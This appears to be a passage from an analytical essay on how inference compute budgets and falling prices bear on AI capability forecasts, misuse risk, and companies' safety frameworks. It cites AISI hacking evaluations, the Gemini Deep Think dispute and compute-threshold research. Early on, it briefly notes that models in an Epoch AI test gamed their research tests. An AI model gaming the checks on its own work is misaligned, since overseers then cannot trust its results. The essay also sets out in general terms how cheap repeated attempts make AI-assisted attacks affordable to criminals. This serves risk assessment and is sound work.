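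Both views treat testability as the limit, but they differ on how much important work can be tested. AI research is the hardest case to classify. Häggström argues that it has much in common with mathematics, and he points out that software engineering and cybersecurity have also advanced tremendously in the past year. But mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity all have good automatic checks, so their progress is as consistent with AI getting better at checkable work as with AI gaining general ability.

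Some of the evidence above favours the narrower story, such as AISI's finding that reliability improved greatly on FrontierMath but not clearly on HealthBench. AI research has tests, but they are noisy, and an AI doing the research can game them, as the models in Epoch AI's training-method test did.

People also argue that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than it looked. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, another prominent writer on AI risk, who accepts this but thinks finding far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than people expect. That is a good reason to be more uncertain about AI research, but not to expect sudden progress in drafting contracts or giving health advice.

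A forecaster can estimate how much a result in one field should change forecasts in another. Suppose models have a 50% chance of doing mathematics at ordinary prices within two years if they will also do legal drafting by then, and a 25% chance if they won't. A mathematical result with a likelihood ratio of 3 for the mathematics forecast then has a ratio of only 1.33 for the legal drafting forecast. That raises a 30% belief about legal drafting to 36%, whereas a ratio of 3 would raise it to 56%. Even an excellent proof should move most forecasts about office work by only a few percentage points.

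### How a current timeline forecast treats cost

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his central estimate for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

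The group's model originally used METR's time horizons, which have no fixed price limit, to set how capable an Automated Coder had to be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes other weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up.

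They therefore added two other measures in August, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies) and revenue. Revenue partly reflects cost, because customers stop paying for work that isn't worth its price.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with AI at roughly this level would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they infer from that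 estimate.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress in judging which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Reports by staff of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per benchmark point | The extra speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
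| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress that feeds on itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's own model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods takes the price of a task as an input. This matters less here than in a forecast about ordinary offices, because an AI company runs its own models at cost, and OpenAI's spending on Navier–Stokes shows how much such a company will pay for one result. The November evidence is also more useful here than a showpiece proof because it covers the overall pace of a company's research, including its failures.

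The mixed-budget problem can still distort these trends. A company's staff may get more help from AI because the models improved, or because each researcher can use far more tokens. Suppose the gain from AI, measured as the speed-up minus 1, doubles every six months while the company triples its token spending per researcher over the same period. If half of that growth comes from the extra tokens, the gain would double only once a year at constant spending. Going from a 2-fold speed-up to a 17-fold one raises the gain from 1 to 16. Those four doublings take two years if spending keeps tripling and four years if it stays constant. By the end of the two years, spending per researcher would have risen 81-fold.

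## What such results should change in risk assessments

A model that succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries could worry a risk assessor, even though a company selling it would need it to work most of the time, because someone who wants to misuse it may need only one success. Misusers can often tell which try worked, since running a software attack shows whether it succeeds. Governments and large criminal groups can also afford budgets that few ordinary customers would pay.

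Much of the five-premise argument is therefore unnecessary. The misuser doesn't need a good success rate, a lower price or a task that resembles office work, and can tell whether a software attack works by running it. The assessor mainly has to establish that the system solved the task and that the success was genuine.

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of attack in 1% of attempts, at $10 each. A criminal who makes 300 attempts spends $3,000 and has a 95% chance of at least one success. This assumes the same chance on every attempt, but some targets would probably fall quickly and others never. That unevenness is a problem for a customer who needs one particular job done, but it matters less to a criminal who can move on to another company. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 Erdős statements, a success rate that would be poor for a mathematician who cares about one problem but enough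 for a criminal with hundreds of possible targets.

### Where more tries help less

Repeated attempts help a misuser much less when each test is slow or dangerous. In the hypothetical cases below, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the cases differ only in how the misuser checks whether it worked.

| How the misuser checks | Tests in a year | Chance of being caught after each failure | Chance of success within the year |
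|---|---|---|---|
| On a private copy of the software | 200 | 0% | 98% |
| With a physical test that takes a month | 12 | 0% | 22% |
| With the same physical test and a risk of discovery | 12 | 5% | 17% |

More computing can't speed up the monthly test, but it could improve the plan being tested. If longer reasoning raised the chance of success per test from 2% to 10%, the chance in the last row would rise from 17% to 58%. For weapons that need laboratory work, an assessor should therefore focus more on how good the model's best single answer becomes with a large budget than on how many answers it can produce.

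Some barriers have little to do with a model's answers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) points out that a working nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which no inference budget can supply.

Hacking is not always easy to retry either, because a failed attempt on a live, defended network can alert the people who run it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the company networks AISI simulates are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access to them. A success there shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that the attack would go unnoticed.

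### What larger budgets revealed about hacking

The best evidence of how much a small test budget can understate a model's capabilities comes from hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests the institute ran with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each ran some of its private tasks on models released through November 2025, AISI with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular with up to 1,000 turns. Extra budget had rarely changed results for earlier models, because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

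These budgets are high only by the standards of testing. An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10, and no run cost more than $60. Irregular's runs mostly cost up to $20, though a few of the hardest approached $100. Many misusers could afford to run such a model for as long as the evaluators did, and evaluators should be able to afford these budgets too. At $10 a run, testing a model five times on each of the 71 hacking tasks in AISI's later study would cost about $3,550.

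Both groups also calculated the cost per success, counting failed attempts. It is very high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. An attacker with little money would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. One with a lot of money and a particular target would spend past that point, so an assessor also needs the results at larger budgets.

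AISI lists several limits. All the tasks involve hacking, the samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely, and the software that manages a long run may account for part of the gain. It also mentions METR results suggesting that scores on some software engineering tasks stop rising at high budgets.

A small token budget can be misleading. In one of AISI's two simulated company networks, no model completed the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an assessor who used the 2.5-million-token cap from AISI's time-horizon tests would have recorded no successes. AISI keeps the cap to compare models over time, but says it understates what they can do. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the network exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that budget.

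### Testing at several budgets and projecting upward

Brown, the OpenAI researcher who wants score-budget curves in place of single numbers, also wants companies' safety frameworks to account for large budgets. In June 2026 he argued that a state could spend more than $10 million on one task. Few evaluators can spend that much on each test item, so he wants them to measure at several budgets they can afford, project the curve to larger budgets, and state how uncertain the projection is.

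The projection is the hard part. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million is about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate rises by about 5.4 points per doubling. An assessor who wants to know the rate at a billion tokens, another 4.3 doublings, has at least three defensible ways to extend the curve:

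| Assumption about the curve beyond 50 million tokens | Success rate at 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| It has reached its plateau | 30% |
| It gains the same number of points per doubling | 53% |
| The odds of success grow by the same factor per doubling | 75% |

The measurements alone can't decide between these. AISI's data fit the middle row best, since success rates rose by roughly equal steps with each doubling, but only within the range it tested. A budget of $10 million is a million times the original $10 for 50 million tokens, or about 20 doublings, and extending the line that far gives an impossible success rate of 138%. A projection is useful across two or three doublings, but across 20 it can show only that the tests don't rule the capability out.

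Brown's proposal works best when evaluators can test at a budget close to the one that worries them. They can match the budget of a criminal with a few thousand dollars, but not that of a state. If performance is still rising at the largest tested budget, they have reason to assume that a state can do more than the test showed.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

This became a public argument when Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode that uses more computing on hard questions, in February 2026. The upgrade scored 84.6% on the second version of the ARC puzzles and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Google made it available to its Ultra subscribers without publishing any safety results.

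Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, asked where the safety report was and said skipping one after such a jump "seems nuts". He also objected that companies attract scrutiny by disclosing risks and can avoid it by disclosing nothing. Google corrected its first statement, then argued that its safety framework didn't require a new assessment. It said it had done extra safety testing anyway and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz found both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

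Brown thought the critics were focused on the wrong problem, because anyone could already build a system around an existing model that used even more computing than Deep Think and was well beyond it in capability. He thought the real failure was that most companies' safety frameworks dated from around 2023, before extra computing at the time of use made much difference. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro with, say, $1,000 of computing per task and good supporting software, releasing Deep Think would hardly have changed the risk, except by making such software easier for casual users to get.

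Mowshowitz replied that testing was needed either way. If outsiders could already match Deep Think's set-up, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with something similar when it first came out. If they couldn't, Deep Think was a new capability and needed its own tests. He also pointed out that much of the difficulty of spending $1,000 well on one question is working out how to do it. A product that works this out for its customers gives a misuser something that money alone did not buy before.

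The upgraded Deep Think later turned out to run on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than on Gemini 3 Pro with more computing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on the same ARC puzzles without Deep Think, so Deep Think added 7.5 points. The new model alone more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score. This weakens Brown's defence of the release, because outsiders could not have got the same result by spending more on the old model. His general argument still holds, and it would have required more testing from every developer, including his own employer.

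Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports tests of Deep Think mode. On biological and chemical weapons, the model gave accurate and usable information but not the complete instructions that would greatly help a poorly or moderately funded group. On hacking, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it after "accounting for inference costs", and the mode did not seem to add capability even at high levels of computing.

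Only the first of these findings accounts for cost, so it is the one that matters for a criminal on a small budget, who would get more from the ordinary mode. An assessor worried about a state needs the second, because a state can ignore the cost. The card doesn't give the amount of computing behind "high levels", so nobody outside Google can tell how far the reassurance extends. The reassurance is also compatible with AISI's results, because Deep Think is only one way to spend more. Another is to let a model keep working and running code for tens of millions of tokens.

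### Price as a temporary barrier

Some dangerous capabilities may at first be too expensive for all but a few people. The high price protects the public, but not for long. The waiting-time formula from the section on prices gives the number of years until people with less money can afford a success that costs $1 million today.

| What the misuser can spend | Price falls 5-fold a year | Price falls 10-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year |
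|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| $10,000 | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| $1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |

Nobody has measured these rates for hacking or weapons work, and they come from benchmarks, where contamination may exaggerate the fall. Two other things could make the barrier weaker than the table suggests. First, a new model can bring both a new capability and a lower price. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Second, a working attack, like a proof, costs almost nothing to copy, so a group that spends $1 million developing one can sell it to a hundred buyers for $10,000 each until someone fixes the flaw.

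The high early price still gives defenders time, because a large company or government agency can also pay it to look for the same flaws and repair them. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people doing defensive work.

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) that thorough tests of reasoning models are expensive, perhaps costing millions of dollars a year, but that the capabilities they reveal soon become cheap enough for many people to use. Cottier concludes that evaluators who wait for the tests to get cheaper will learn about a capability at about the time everyone else gets it.

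His argument can be illustrated with a capability that first costs $1 million per success and whose price falls 5- to 10-fold a year. An evaluator who can spend $10,000 per success will see it no earlier than a misuser with the same budget. An evaluator with $100,000 per success will see it 1.0 to 1.4 years before that misuser, and one with $1 million will see it 2.0 to 2.9 years before. Each tenfold increase in the testing budget therefore adds a little over a year to build a safeguard.

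Whether tests on the scale Cottier describes are worth the money depends on the harm in question. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, so leading companies can afford such tests. Academic groups and smaller public institutes often can't. They could spend heavily on a few tasks and use small budgets for the rest, but they would have to guess correctly which tasks are most worrying.

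### Do returns to computing run out?

If extra computing soon stopped helping, high-budget misuse would be a much smaller problem. Whether it does also matters a lot for a proposal by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. The team wants an international agreement prohibiting training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Such a limit would be easier to get around if people could make a small, legal model dangerous by letting it think for longer. Ord raised this worry in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay on the website of the research group Forethought.

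Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested it on published benchmark results. He was a fellow in MIRI's programme and wrote in his own name, so the paper is not the institute's official view. He compared the best scores at different token budgets, for models released in different half-years and trained with different amounts of computing. He found that:

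- Scores flattened beyond some number of tokens in every period.
- Models trained with more computing scored higher at every token budget.
- On harder benchmarks, a larger model usually gained more from each extra token than a smaller one.

On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times the compute reached with 111,000. The paper describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ only about 14-fold. With either figure, a small model can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in training compute by using more tokens when it runs, but only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that limits on training compute remain useful, and that regulators should account for some extra capability from compute used at run time.

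These results look more reassuring than AISI's, but part of the difference is in how the results are described. AISI's rising curves also show diminishing returns, because if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each extra token adds less than the one before. Diminishing returns limit a criminal with $1,000 far more than a state, which can afford many more doublings.

A plateau is a stronger claim, because it means no amount of spending would raise the score further. Several of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, consist of questions with short answers, where a model may soon run out of useful things to think about. Scores also can't go above 100%, so any good model's curve must flatten. Both limits apply less to a long hacking task, in which the model keeps learning from what it tries. In his data, newer models could also use more tokens on most benchmarks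 before their scores stopped rising. An assessor should therefore treat a plateau as a finding about one model on one kind of task, and measure it again for the next model.

He takes more seriously the related concern that developers could repeat distillation in a loop, using expensive runs of each model to train the next. He can't tell from public data whether companies do this, but he thinks the conditions for it are in place. If they do, the computing used for today's expensive runs would contribute to tomorrow's ordinary model, and a limit on training compute would not count some of it.

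### What the safety frameworks require

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would be dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. The companies all recognise in some way that a test can underestimate a model, but they treat the testing budget differently.

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators seek to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own evaluators do, and concludes that it needs conservative tests. It makes an exception for the automation of AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does. The exception is reasonable because Google's own researchers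 are high-budget users and would notice the effect on their work.

The same part of the framework requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for its safety. It doesn't mention a mode that only runs the same model with more compute, which is what many people at first thought the new Deep Think was.

OpenAI's governance framework treats a one-time test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. This is the right approach when performance is still rising with the test budget. But the framework's sections on analysing and accepting risk don't specify how large that budget should be, and a lower bound from a small budget may be far below the model's actual capability.

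OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework defines its "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how risky a training run is. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them. A safety case would be a natural place to state the budget behind every claim that a model can't do something.

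One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concerns new chemical and biological weapons and is defined by what a "well-resourced team" could achieve with the model. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. An assessor can use this to decide what budget to assume for an attacker, which a general promise of thorough testing would not specify, but it doesn't cover the evaluator's budget.

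Another of Anthropic's thresholds applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. A model that could do this at 25 times the cost of the staff would not meet that condition. If prices fell fivefold a year, it would meet it a year later with no gain in ability. A second trigger, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation, could apply to an expensive system sooner.

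The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has the most detailed provisions. Signatories agree to adjust test conditions, including how much computing a model may use, so that they don't underestimate its capabilities. They also agree to match relevant misusers' skill at getting the most out of the model, and to give their evaluators enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer's framework, has a separate heading for adequate evaluation resources.

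These provisions don't set a token or dollar budget for the tests or require results at more than one budget. Two developers could follow the same rule and test equally capable models, one at 2 million tokens and the other at 50 million. In AISI's example, the first would find a 5% success rate and the second 30%, and only the second might conclude that its model had crossed a threshold. A fixed number in the rules would soon be out of date, so it would probably work better to require developers to publish the curve of success rate against budget and the largest budget they tried.

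### What an assessor should record

A risk assessment that reports only whether a model passed can't show how much the result depends on spending. Adding four entries would make it much more useful. In the invented example below, a model succeeded in 2 of 80 attempts at a dangerous task, and each attempt cost $25,000.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Largest budget tested | $25,000 per attempt and $2 million in total, or $1 million per success |
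| Slope at that budget | The success rate was still rising by 1 point per doubling, so 2.5% is a lower bound |
| Who could pay | A state now, and a group with $10,000 in 1.8 to 2.9 years |
| When the safeguard must be ready | Before release against states, and within 1.8 years against small groups |

The last entry uses the fastest of the three rates of price decline, because deploying a safeguard a year late does more harm than deploying it a year early. If this safeguard takes nine months to build, work on it has to start within about a year. Safeguards also cost money to run. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

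The deadline comes much sooner in two cases. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it without the developer's monitoring, so the price table has to be settled before release rather than two years later. Inside an AI company, price is hardly a barrier, because the company can give its own agents millions of dollars' worth of computing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level on 1 September 2026, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

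An assessor also has to redo these entries whenever the model changes, even if its name stays the same. No model had completed AISI's second simulated network until AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.
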